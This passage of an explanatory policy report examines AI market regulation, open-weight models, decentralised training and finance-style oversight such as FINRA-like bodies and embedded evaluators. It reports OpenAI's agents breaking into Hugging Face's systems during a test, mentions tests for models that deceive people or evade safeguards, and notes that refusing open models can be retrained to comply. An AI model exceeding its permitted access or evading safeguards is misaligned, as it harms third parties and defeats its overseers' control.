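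| Do not discriminate unjustly against competing applications | No effect, because the Pentagon is not a competitor | OpenAI would have to show that it was not protecting Codex |

Traditional common carriage is closest to the first version. It would have given the Pentagon a right to buy Claude, but not on special terms. It also would not have protected Anthropic from the supply-chain designation, since a duty on sellers does not limit what a customer may do in return. That protection has to come from the courts or from a narrower purchasing law.

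In the Cursor dispute, a regulator would have had to decide whether broken promises by Twitter and xAI justified cutting off a different company with the same owner. Those broken promises are relevant because SpaceX could pass OpenAI's output from Cursor to the team that trains Grok. But the regulator could have asked first whether audits, or penalties for misusing the output, would be enough. The December agreement suggests that OpenAI was willing to accept some lesser protection. If the law had required the two companies to look for such a protection before OpenAI announced a cut-off date, programmers might have avoided the three months of uncertainty.

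A model developer that could not own applications would have had less reason to shut out Cursor. Jayapal's proposal would instead separate infrastructure from AI systems. SpaceX would have to choose between its data centres and its AI business, but that separation alone would let it keep both Grok and Cursor if it gave up the data centres. Separating models from applications would have prevented SpaceX from buying Cursor while it owned xAI, but it would also force OpenAI to give up Codex and probably ChatGPT.

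### Objections

A duty to serve could force a developer to help people do harm. The usual reply is that common carriers may refuse dangerous cargo, and Ramzanali and Wheeler object only to "unjust" discrimination. A law could let developers refuse uses on published safety grounds if they applied the same rules to everyone. It could also let them suspend an account at once and explain later, so that a developer that saw a customer breaking into a hospital's network would not have to wait for a hearing.

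This works for criminal uses but leaves the Pentagon dispute unresolved, because a company's staff may refuse to assist surveillance even when it is lawful. If a regulator decides which moral objections are reasonable, and the president can dismiss that regulator, the government is in effect judging its own request. A better rule would depend on how easily the customer can find another supplier. The developer should be free to refuse a customer who has alternatives, but if there are none, it could be required to give only enough notice and help for the customer to move elsewhere. The Pentagon's demand for up to six more months of Claude suggests that it needed time to switch more than a permanent right to the model.

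Another objection is that AI changes too quickly for price rules. The regulator in the earlier example assumed the model would last three years. If a better model replaces it after one, the developer must collect $1.92 billion in that year to recover the same costs, and the average price rises from 11.2 cents to 19.2 cents. Nobody knows in advance which price is right. Telecommunications law had a similar problem with its categories. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* describes how the separate telephone and television industries began to merge once calls and television both became digital data.

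Narechania and Sitaraman (2023) replied, in an earlier draft of their article, that important parts of AI are stable enough to regulate even while the technology develops. They also expected rules set in advance to work better than antitrust cases brought after the damage is done. The reply is convincing for equal treatment, which does not require the regulator to calculate a fair price. If the maker of one programming tool pays $2 for a certain amount of text and a similar customer pays $3, the regulator can ask the model's developer to explain the difference. OpenAI's own tool, Codex, is harder to compare because OpenAI does not have to bill itself. The regulator would need OpenAI to keep separate accounts for its model and tool businesses, or to separate them fully. The reply is much less convincing for traditional price rules, because the regulator would have to forecast how long every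 model will stay in use.

The last worry is that regulation could make a monopoly permanent. The American telephone company AT&T operated as a regulated monopoly for most of the twentieth century, until the government broke it up in 1984. Sam Altman has said he sees a future in which intelligence is a utility like electricity or water. A leading developer might welcome utility status if it brought guaranteed returns and kept out new competitors. Sitaraman acknowledges that some critics see all public utility regulation as regulatory capture because businesses can benefit from it, but replies that its goals included both helping an industry to grow and preventing abuses.

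Licences and guaranteed returns tend to protect established companies, while equal service and separation rules make it easier for others to compete with them. Lawmakers could therefore start with an equal service rule that applies to a developer only while it is dominant, for example while it has more than 20% of the market. As with the bank-style score, the result would depend on the data used. The rule would cover OpenAI under one of the market share estimates given earlier, and no developer under the other.

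## Open-weight models and training shared among many owners

A duty to serve would protect customers from a supplier that wants to refuse them, but a customer with its own copy of the model doesn't need that protection. Several companies, most of them Chinese, now publish the weights of models close to the frontier. Some start-ups also want to train models on machines that belong to many owners, so that no single company controls the training.

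### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

An open-weight model is not necessarily open source. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* explains that a true open-source model also comes with its training data and code. With the weights alone, people can run and alter a model, but they cannot see what it was trained on or rebuild it.

According to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), the top open models are about one terabyte in size and fit on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, the main type of AI chip, but a cluster of a few can run it. A medium-sized company could therefore run a model it could never have trained. Serving millions of people would still take a data centre.

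A bank that runs its own copy of an open-weight model would still have it after an order like the one that stopped Claude Fable 5. But if the developer later finds a serious flaw, it can only publish a corrected version and hope that users install it. The bank probably would, but a criminal who benefits from the flaw would keep the old version.

The developer of a hosted model can monitor requests, block dangerous ones and ban users. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who publishes the weights gives up these options permanently. Users can also retrain a model that refuses harmful requests so that it complies, then share the altered copy.

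### How far open models trail closed ones

The leading open-weight developers are Z.ai (GLM), Moonshot AI (Kimi), DeepSeek, and Alibaba (Qwen). All four are Chinese. OpenAI and Google have also published weights, but not those of their best models.

Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models as a lag, meaning how long ago the best closed models were as good as the best open ones are now. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates.

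| What the test measures | Lag of the best open models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, January–May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity, mid-2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |

The estimate for general ability uses an index that combines many tests. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on this index when it came out in April 2026, and Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. These scores are so imprecise that even the gap between Kimi K2.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out three days later, is uncertain. Epoch AI gives a range of about 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6 and 155 to 166 for GPT-5.5.

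AISI found that open-weight models lagged behind closed ones in cybersecurity by 6–10 months through most of 2025, and that the gap had since narrowed. In one exercise, models attacked a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one would usually be harder to attack.

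A shorter lag does not necessarily mean a smaller difference in ability. If closed models gain two points a month on a test, a four-month lag leaves open models eight points behind. If closed models speed up to four points a month, the same lag leaves open models sixteen points behind. This matters in cybersecurity because two closed models of April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps UK AISI had measured. Open models had yet to match them that summer. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and its American counterpart, found Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the latest closed models.

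### Training on many owners' machines

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps, each based on a new batch of text. To save time, a developer puts identical copies of the model on several machines, feeds each copy different text, and averages their adjustments after every step. The averaging requires very fast connections between the machines, which is one reason developers put so many chips in one building.

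Newer methods need far less communication:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy alone, for example for 500 steps.
3. It calculates how far its weights have moved and compresses the result by storing each change less precisely.
4. The sites exchange these changes, apply the average to the shared copy, and start again.

If a model has 10 billion weights of two bytes each, a full update is 20 gigabytes. Over 10,000 steps, ignoring overheads, each site would send the following amounts.

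| Arrangement | Exchanges | Data sent by each site |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange after every step | 10,000 | 200,000 GB |
| Exchange every 500 steps | 20 | 400 GB |
| The same, with updates compressed to a quarter | 20 | 100 GB |

A full update takes 160 seconds to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. If a training step took 20 seconds, a site that exchanged updates after every step would spend eight-ninths of its time waiting. If it compressed the updates and exchanged them every 500 steps, it would wait 40 seconds after each stretch of nearly three hours of training. Longer intervals further reduce the data sent, but the sites' copies of the model diverge more, and averaging them may produce a worse model.

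*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two uses of these methods that people often confuse. In distributed training, one company coordinates machines in several places, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. This helps a company that cannot get enough electricity at one site, but it does not spread control. In decentralised training, many owners contribute machines, ideally with nobody in charge.

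By mid-2025 the start-ups Prime Intellect and Nous Research had each trained models with about 10 billion weights on GPUs on different continents. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 exchanged updates every 38 minutes. These models did worse on tests than others of similar size, though the start-ups mainly wanted to show that such training was possible. A later model, INTELLECT-2, seemed to do worse than the model it started from. Kryś and colleagues could not tell whether the shared training was the cause.

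These training runs were also tiny by frontier standards. A common rule of thumb puts the number of calculations needed for training at six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. By that rule, a model with 10 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²² calculations. Epoch AI estimates 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, about 100 times as many, and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, more than 8,000 times as many, though it calls the Grok figure speculative.

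At its peak, Folding@home, a protein research project that runs on volunteers' computers, had about 280,000 GPUs and passed 10¹⁸ calculations per second. At that speed, training the 10-billion-weight model would take 17 hours and training Grok 4 would take about 16 years. The comparison is rough because training an AI model uses machines very differently than Folding@home does.

Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay ahead, since they can adopt any useful method the start-ups invent and run it on far more chips. Shared training could still matter if the current open-weight developers stopped publishing their weights, because other groups could use it to train capable, though weaker, models.

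### What users gain

The clearest benefit of open-weight models is price competition. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, based on the developers' advertised prices. Any company with suitable hardware can sell access to an open-weight model, so its developer cannot keep the price far above the cost of running it.

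A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers does not have to send patients' records to anyone, but if it rents access from a hosting company, it has to trust that company with them. Shared training could let several hospitals train a model on their combined records while each keeps its own. Kryś and colleagues think this access to private data may give decentralised training an advantage over the large companies.

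Since the Fable order, independence has become the most important reason for many governments and businesses to use open-weight models. The Cato Institute values open models partly as a check on governments that might interfere with access to information. Open models also protect users from companies. OpenAI could threaten to cut off Cursor, but it could not have withdrawn weights that Cursor had already downloaded. Open weights offer less protection against shared errors, because thousands of businesses may adapt the same published model and inherit the same flaw.

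### Misuse and the marginal risk test

Criminals can also download the weights. Researchers at CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). The same month, Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

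Defenders can use the same models. Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts many open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks such systems could stop millions of other attacks. The risk researcher Henry Papadatos calls this overstated, because a hospital cannot change its methods in a week as a criminal group can. His argument is more convincing than Delangue's when applied to hospitals and small firms, which often take months to install updates. A software company with its own security team is much better placed to benefit from these models.

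The marginal risk test measures how much releasing a model adds to what people can already do, taking existing defences into account. Kryś and colleagues recommend it for decentralised AI. Evidence of misuse alone does not show whether a developer should have published a model, because people might have done the same harm with another tool. If the best available open model can complete 40 of 100 hacking tasks and a new one can complete 45, releasing the new model adds five tasks.

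Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained them to be as capable as possible in biology. It found that another open-weight model already performed at or near the same level, and concluded that the release might add a small amount of risk.

The test can miss a large total increase when releases come in quick succession. If eight developers each add five tasks, open models go from 40 tasks to 80, although every release looked minor. Regulators could correct for this by also measuring against a fixed starting date, or by capping the ability of open models.

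In December 2026 DeepSeek adopted a policy that resembles the marginal risk test, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. The company will assess each new model for its usefulness in cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and mass manipulation, and for the risk of humans losing control of it.

| Level | How the model compares with rivals | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
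|---|---|---|
| L1 | weaker than the best open models | standard checks |
| L2 | as good as the best open models or better, but weaker than the best closed ones | a further risk assessment and approval by its ethics committee, perhaps with a staged release |
| L3 | as good as the best closed models or better in at least one dangerous area | evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

If DeepSeek cannot show that margin for an L3 model, it may delay the release, substitute another model or limit some abilities. It could still sell access to the model as a hosted service. The policy is sensible for a single company, but the levels depend on what rivals release. Once another developer publishes a more capable model, a DeepSeek model that would have been L2 can drop to L1 and need only the standard checks. If every developer used this scheme, the least cautious one would set the standard for all.

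Developers can also try to make a model less dangerous before they release it. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model and Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published GLM-5.3 in August. If closed models can find security holes several months before open ones can, such warnings can give defenders those months to repair them.

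### Losing the option to restrain AI

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks whether governments could still stop further AI development if they one day decided it was too dangerous. This concern goes beyond the harm from any one release.

His plan would ban training above a set amount of computing, put large clusters of AI chips in monitored data centres, and let countries verify one another's compliance. It relies on training being much easier to detect than the use of a finished model. Inspectors could plausibly monitor sites with 10,000 or more GPUs, but not every small cluster capable of running a finished model. So if someone published the weights of a catastrophically dangerous model, a ban on training would come too late. Barnett rates such a release as "almost impossible" to reverse, whereas he thinks governments could reverse the growth of AI companies'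 political influence.

He does not say that existing models are this dangerous, and his plan would let people keep using them. But he counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to cause such harm, or if it could substantially help build a more dangerous successor. He wants governments to act early because he thinks nobody will be able to recognise the point of no return in advance. Shared training concerns him because it could eventually produce dangerous models on groups of machines too small for the plan to cover.

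The argument for waiting is that a developer can still publish a model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are published. This is a strong reason to delay releasing a model whose abilities nobody understands yet, but a weaker reason to withhold one for years, because people go without its benefits for all of that time.

Barnett also wants to keep chip production among a few producers and to reduce direct chip sales to small buyers, who would rent computing from large cloud companies instead. He describes the present drawbacks as relatively small. This seems to understate them, because his recommendations would make hospitals, universities and small countries more dependent on the companies and governments whose power worries supporters of open models. A government that could restrain all AI development could also use that ability against a rival or a critic. People will probably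 accept these drawbacks only if they think catastrophic AI is likely within a few years.

### What happened in decentralised finance

Groups that train a model together also have to decide what it learns, who can change it and how to share any income. Decentralised finance has tried to make similar decisions without a central authority. Its programs handle loans and trades without a bank and run on blockchains, which are records that many computers keep jointly. Users often govern these programs through a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), in which people vote with tokens they can buy and sell.

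In 2021 economists at the Bank for International Settlements argued that this decentralisation is partly an illusion. Nobody can write a program that anticipates every situation, so someone has to decide when to change its rules or respond to an attack. Usually the people with the most tokens decide, often founders and early investors. Some blockchains also give larger coin holders more influence over recording transactions. The economists saw this as an opportunity for regulators, who could hold the decision-makers responsible.

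Later research on voting supports them. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of hundreds of DAOs. In 342 of them, voters who each had more than 5% of the votes cast on a proposal together held 76.2% of the voting power. Average participation was about 6.3%, compared with 70–80% in ordinary companies. In another sample of 872 DAOs, project insiders had enough votes to decide the outcome alone in about 66 (7.54%).

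Low turnout makes voting power even more concentrated. If an organisation has 10,000 tokens and only 1,000 are used to vote, someone with 501 tokens, about 5% of the total, can win. In 2024 an investor known as Humpy bought enough tokens in Compound, a lending service, to pass a proposal moving 30% of its reserves to a vault the investor controlled.

One advantage these organisations have over most AI companies is that anyone can see the votes and work out who has power. In more than nine out of ten DAOs in the larger sample, insiders could not decide alone.

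In *Counterweights and Complementarities*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) propose using blockchains to counter the concentration of AI, for example by letting people pool their data and decide together how developers may use it. They concede that using a blockchain does not guarantee decentralisation. A blockchain also does not supply the chips needed for training. If a shared training project gave votes in proportion to the computing power members contributed, the owner of the largest data centre could outvote thousands of volunteers.

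Members who lose a vote have better options in open-weight AI than in decentralised finance. Compound's users could copy its program but not the money in its reserves. Someone who disagrees with the direction of an open-weight model can copy the whole model and develop it separately, at least until a better one makes it obsolete.

### Where control gathers again

A model stays available once its weights are published, but users also want its successors, and the few companies that can afford to train them can stop publishing weights. Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026 that Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. DeepSeek's new policy would let it do the same.

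The leading open-weight developers also answer to one government, China's. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI, but also for security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argued in August that China had not yet decided how to balance these aims. In October, China's commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The draft could also restrict the use of "world-leading" language models abroad. A European company that chose Qwen to avoid depending on the US government may therefore depend on the Chinese government for its next upgrade.

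Hosting is less of a bottleneck because several hosts can run the same weights. American companies such as Fireworks and Together, for example, offer Chinese models. Most organisations do not own enough chips to run the largest open models, so they rent access, and a host can refuse them. But a customer that loses one host can move to another without having to test a different model.

All these hosts need chips, and one company supplies 86% of AI accelerators. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a developer has published a model, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious chokepoint for large-scale use, but controls on new chips would do little to stop a small group that already has enough of them to run a downloaded model.

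Public money could reduce dependence on a few developers. Li and colleagues propose that governments fund open models as an alternative to private companies' models. A later government could not take such a model away from users, but it could stop paying for new versions.

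## Industry self-regulation and resident examiners, borrowed from finance

Even if governments fund open models, many people will keep using private companies' models, so somebody has to check what those companies do. In 2026 AI executives proposed versions of two long-established checks on private firms in American finance. Stockbrokers pay for a private body that polices them under government supervision, and government examiners work inside the largest banks.

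### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit body that oversees American stockbrokers. It writes and enforces rules, licenses brokers, watches trading for manipulation, settles disputes and is funded by its members' fees, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). A body that an industry runs under a public regulator is called a self-regulatory organisation.

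Federal law requires almost any firm that trades securities for the public to belong to FINRA, so expulsion usually puts a firm out of business. If a broker makes needless trades in a pensioner's account to earn commissions, FINRA can demand the records, fine the firm and ban the broker from the industry. The broker can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that regulates securities markets, and then to a federal court. The SEC must also approve most changes to FINRA's rules.

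Ramzanali and Lenhart stress that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress as well as standards that brokers chose for themselves, and that courts have tied its legitimacy to the SEC's supervision. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body that could keep a model off the market would probably face similar lawsuits, so Congress would need to give a public agency authority over it.

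### Hassabis's proposal

Lawfare published a proposal for a FINRA for AI in April 2026, and Google published its own version in June. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, took up the idea in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He called for a standards body with industry funding, federal oversight, and a board that included independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

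The body would choose a set of tests and decide what scores make a model "frontier-class". At first, developers would voluntarily submit such models for review up to 30 days before release. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help test whether a model could assist with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it deceived people or evaded its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were public. Less capable models would be exempt. If the danger grew, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

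The mandatory stage would resemble FINRA, but the voluntary stage would be much weaker. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can usually anger one without risking much of its income. In the voluntary stage, an AI developer that disliked the body's results could leave, and if six developers paid equal shares, one departure would cost the body a sixth of its income. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory.

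Testing before release would also miss harm that happens before then. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests. FINRA can examine a broker's records at any time, and an AI body would need a similar power to examine models that developers use only internally.

Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Sam Altman and Elon Musk praised the idea, while Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a mistake. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy report in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped prepare a plan on the same model, and that the White House was reviewing it in July. On 2 December, Ramzanali and Lenhart still listed such a body among ideas for legislation.

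OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been designing a self-regulatory body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, writes that they plan to launch it by early 2027, and that Altman told his staff the companies would have to create it without the government. It would resemble FINRA, which regulates US brokers, but without a government agency supervising it as the SEC supervises FINRA.

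### The White House accord and SB 813

On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord with executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business. The companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The auditor's reports go to a committee, which Zuckerberg explained is each company's own board. Görgen points out that no public authority receives the reports or can punish a company that breaks its pledge.

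Auditors of company accounts also report to a committee of the board, but their work has protections that the accord lacks: the law requires listed companies to be audited, investors can read the auditor's opinion, and public authorities inspect the auditors.

California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney first introduced it in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general license private organisations to certify AI models. The bill would have rewarded developers of certified models with a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Developers could have chosen among the licensed organisations, which might have encouraged those organisations to compete by being lenient. Before the 2008 crisis, banks that sold mortgage bonds could similarly choose which agencies rated the bonds, and paid for the ratings.

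| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | White House accord | SB 813 as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | nearly all brokers who serve the public, by law | frontier developers, voluntarily at first | companies that signed | developers that want a certificate |
| Who chooses the checker | the law | the law, once review is compulsory | the company | the developer, from a licensed list |
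| Cost of failing | fines, suspension or expulsion | eventually, no release in the US | none | no certificate, so no extra legal defence |
| Public authority above it | SEC | federal oversight, agency not named | none | state attorney general |

States are going further than the accord. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that an Illinois law will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and that California will soon designate and oversee organisations that verify AI risks.

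### Bank examiners and embedded evaluators

American regulators keep permanent teams of examiners at the largest banks, often with desks in the building. The examiners read internal reports, question staff and check samples of loans, and the law entitles them to see any record. When they find a weakness, they tell the bank to fix it. If the bank does not, regulators can fine it, remove managers or restrict its business. In 2018, after staff at Wells Fargo had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing. It lifted the limit in 2025.

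Anthropic's Dario Amodei used these examiners as a model in his 12 September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that AI was advancing faster because models were helping to build their successors, and that recent incidents showed safety work falling behind. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes Amodei's plan to place evaluators inside every frontier developer, set common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democracies, and try to reach agreements with authoritarian states.

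Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, since the other steps need other parties. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) notes that limits on the pace would also need an exemption from antitrust law, because competitors that agree to slow down look like a cartel. In finance, members of the New York Stock Exchange fixed their commissions for most of its history, and in 1975 the Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law did not forbid this because the SEC supervised the exchange. Public supervision can make cooperation legal, but customers may still pay too much if the supervisor is lax.

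Amodei promised evaluators the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish without editorial control. OpenAI made a similar pledge within days. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the negotiations that followed, who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve whole reports.

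On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving such access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. The six METR researchers received company computers, office space and internal tools, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). They cannot see customers' data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, which works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

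OpenAI has moved more slowly. In October it said it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had just dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whichever account is correct, evaluators will learn little if employees are afraid to talk to them.

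A bank cannot choose its examiners, send them away or edit what they tell the regulator. Anthropic chose METR, and no law would prevent it from ending the arrangement. The team also has only six people. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that this is too few to audit a frontier developer, and that the comparison with bank examiners therefore counts against Anthropic. Suzu Labs sells security services, but his point about the team's size is hard to dispute, because six people have to follow the work of a whole company while designing their own tests.

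Embedded evaluators have one advantage over American bank examiners. The examiners' findings are confidential, whereas METR can tell the public when it disagrees with Anthropic. It did so on 5 November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which it had begun before the embedding scheme. METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

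The same day's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* from METR (2026) shows the limits of publication. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said the details would help other developers go faster. That may be true, but it leaves the public having to trust METR's conclusions. A public examiner with a legal right to the full evidence could check them without publishing anything.

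### What the examiners did at Silicon Valley Bank

Access and legal powers are not enough if nobody uses them. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and the authorities closed the bank the next day.

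The Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision, published that April, found that examiners had identified many of the problems. In 2021 they criticised the bank's preparations for a rush of withdrawals but rated its liquidity satisfactory. In 2022 they lowered their rating of its management and began drafting an agreement requiring the bank to fix its problems, but they had not finished it when the bank failed. By then the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. When its own tests showed that it was too exposed to changes in interest rates, it had changed the assumptions in the tests.

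Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Michael Barr, who led the review, had taken charge of supervision only in July 2022, so he had an incentive to blame earlier policies. But the delays continued under him, which makes its criticism of the delays more credible.

A rule that forces officials to act can reduce this kind of delay. Since 1991, American regulators have had to take set steps as a bank's capital falls below certain levels. The rule did not help with Silicon Valley Bank, because accounting rules let the bank leave most of its losses on bonds out of its capital figures. AI regulators would have the same problem if they tied automatic limits to tests that missed a dangerous ability.

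### Evidence of capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. After the 2008 crisis, the New York Fed asked the finance professor David Beim to review its bank supervision. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to banks and a culture that discouraged them from speaking up. Examiners who share an office with bankers also depend on them for information, as will evaluators embedded in AI companies.

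*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared how strictly federal and state regulators rate the same American banks. The two take turns examining many banks on a fixed schedule. Federal regulators lowered ratings almost twice as often as state regulators. The paper linked the states' leniency to concern for local economies and, to some extent, to differences in resources, but not to officials hoping for jobs at banks. A rule against evaluators joining AI companies might therefore do less to keep them strict than a larger budget or some distance from the local industry.

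*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models a self-regulatory organisation that serves its members. In the model, the organisation investigates fraud less often than customers would want. If the government can also investigate, the organisation becomes stricter to give the government no reason to step in. A public regulator can therefore improve self-regulation even if it seldom acts.

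The evidence on FINRA is mixed. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used FINRA's public records and found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a history of misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of the advisers who lost their jobs found new ones in the industry within a year. The pressure group Better Markets, which Ramzanali and Lenhart cite, sees little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately, even with SEC oversight. Neither source shows that a government agency would have done better, and FINRA's public records at least let customers look up an adviser's past.

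### What Amodei asked of Congress

In a second essay, on 30 November, Amodei asked for laws. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists his five principles:

- risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally;
- independent testing, with government power to block unsafe models;
- embedded evaluators;
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help develop its successors;
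- safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance further.

According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the power to block would cover training as well as use if a model's abilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in its safeguards. This resembles the limit on Wells Fargo, which could not grow until it had fixed its controls. Another advantage of the waiting period is that it would start automatically, whereas Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had to build a case before they could slow the bank down. Outsiders cannot easily see what a company uses its newest model for, so embedded evaluators would probably have to check that the company was waiting.

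Anthropic has done some of this already. It has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused new frontier releases until it is better at detecting misuse. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that it also keeps new frontier models out of research on future models for 14 days, with an exception for safety work, although InfoCom describes this as a planned trial. Fourteen days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei wants the law to require.

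Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than a federal law, and that complying with the federal law should not protect companies from lawsuits, as certification would have under the first version of SB 813. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports both points but doubts that the risk assessments would constrain companies much, because a company could satisfy the law with a document that didn't reflect what it actually did. He also thinks the promise of employee-like access has not been fully kept in practice.

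Anthropic has lobbied for less strict rules than the essay proposes. The leaked draft bill mentioned earlier would have overridden state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports, and let companies pay the evaluators who check their models.

### The dispute over who should check

In October 2025, while he was still at the White House, David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to bring about rules that hurt start-ups. The argument is that large companies can bear costs that would ruin smaller ones. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it would take 4% of revenue at a company that earns $500 million, but 0.04% at one that earns $50 billion. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, made a similar charge after the second essay.

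A threshold deals with most of this objection. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier. The waiting period would also slow the leading companies while firms below the threshold caught up, which a company trying to shut out competitors would be unlikely to want. The leaked bill fits Sacks's charge better, since companies that pay their own evaluators and escape stricter state laws get credit for being regulated with little burden.

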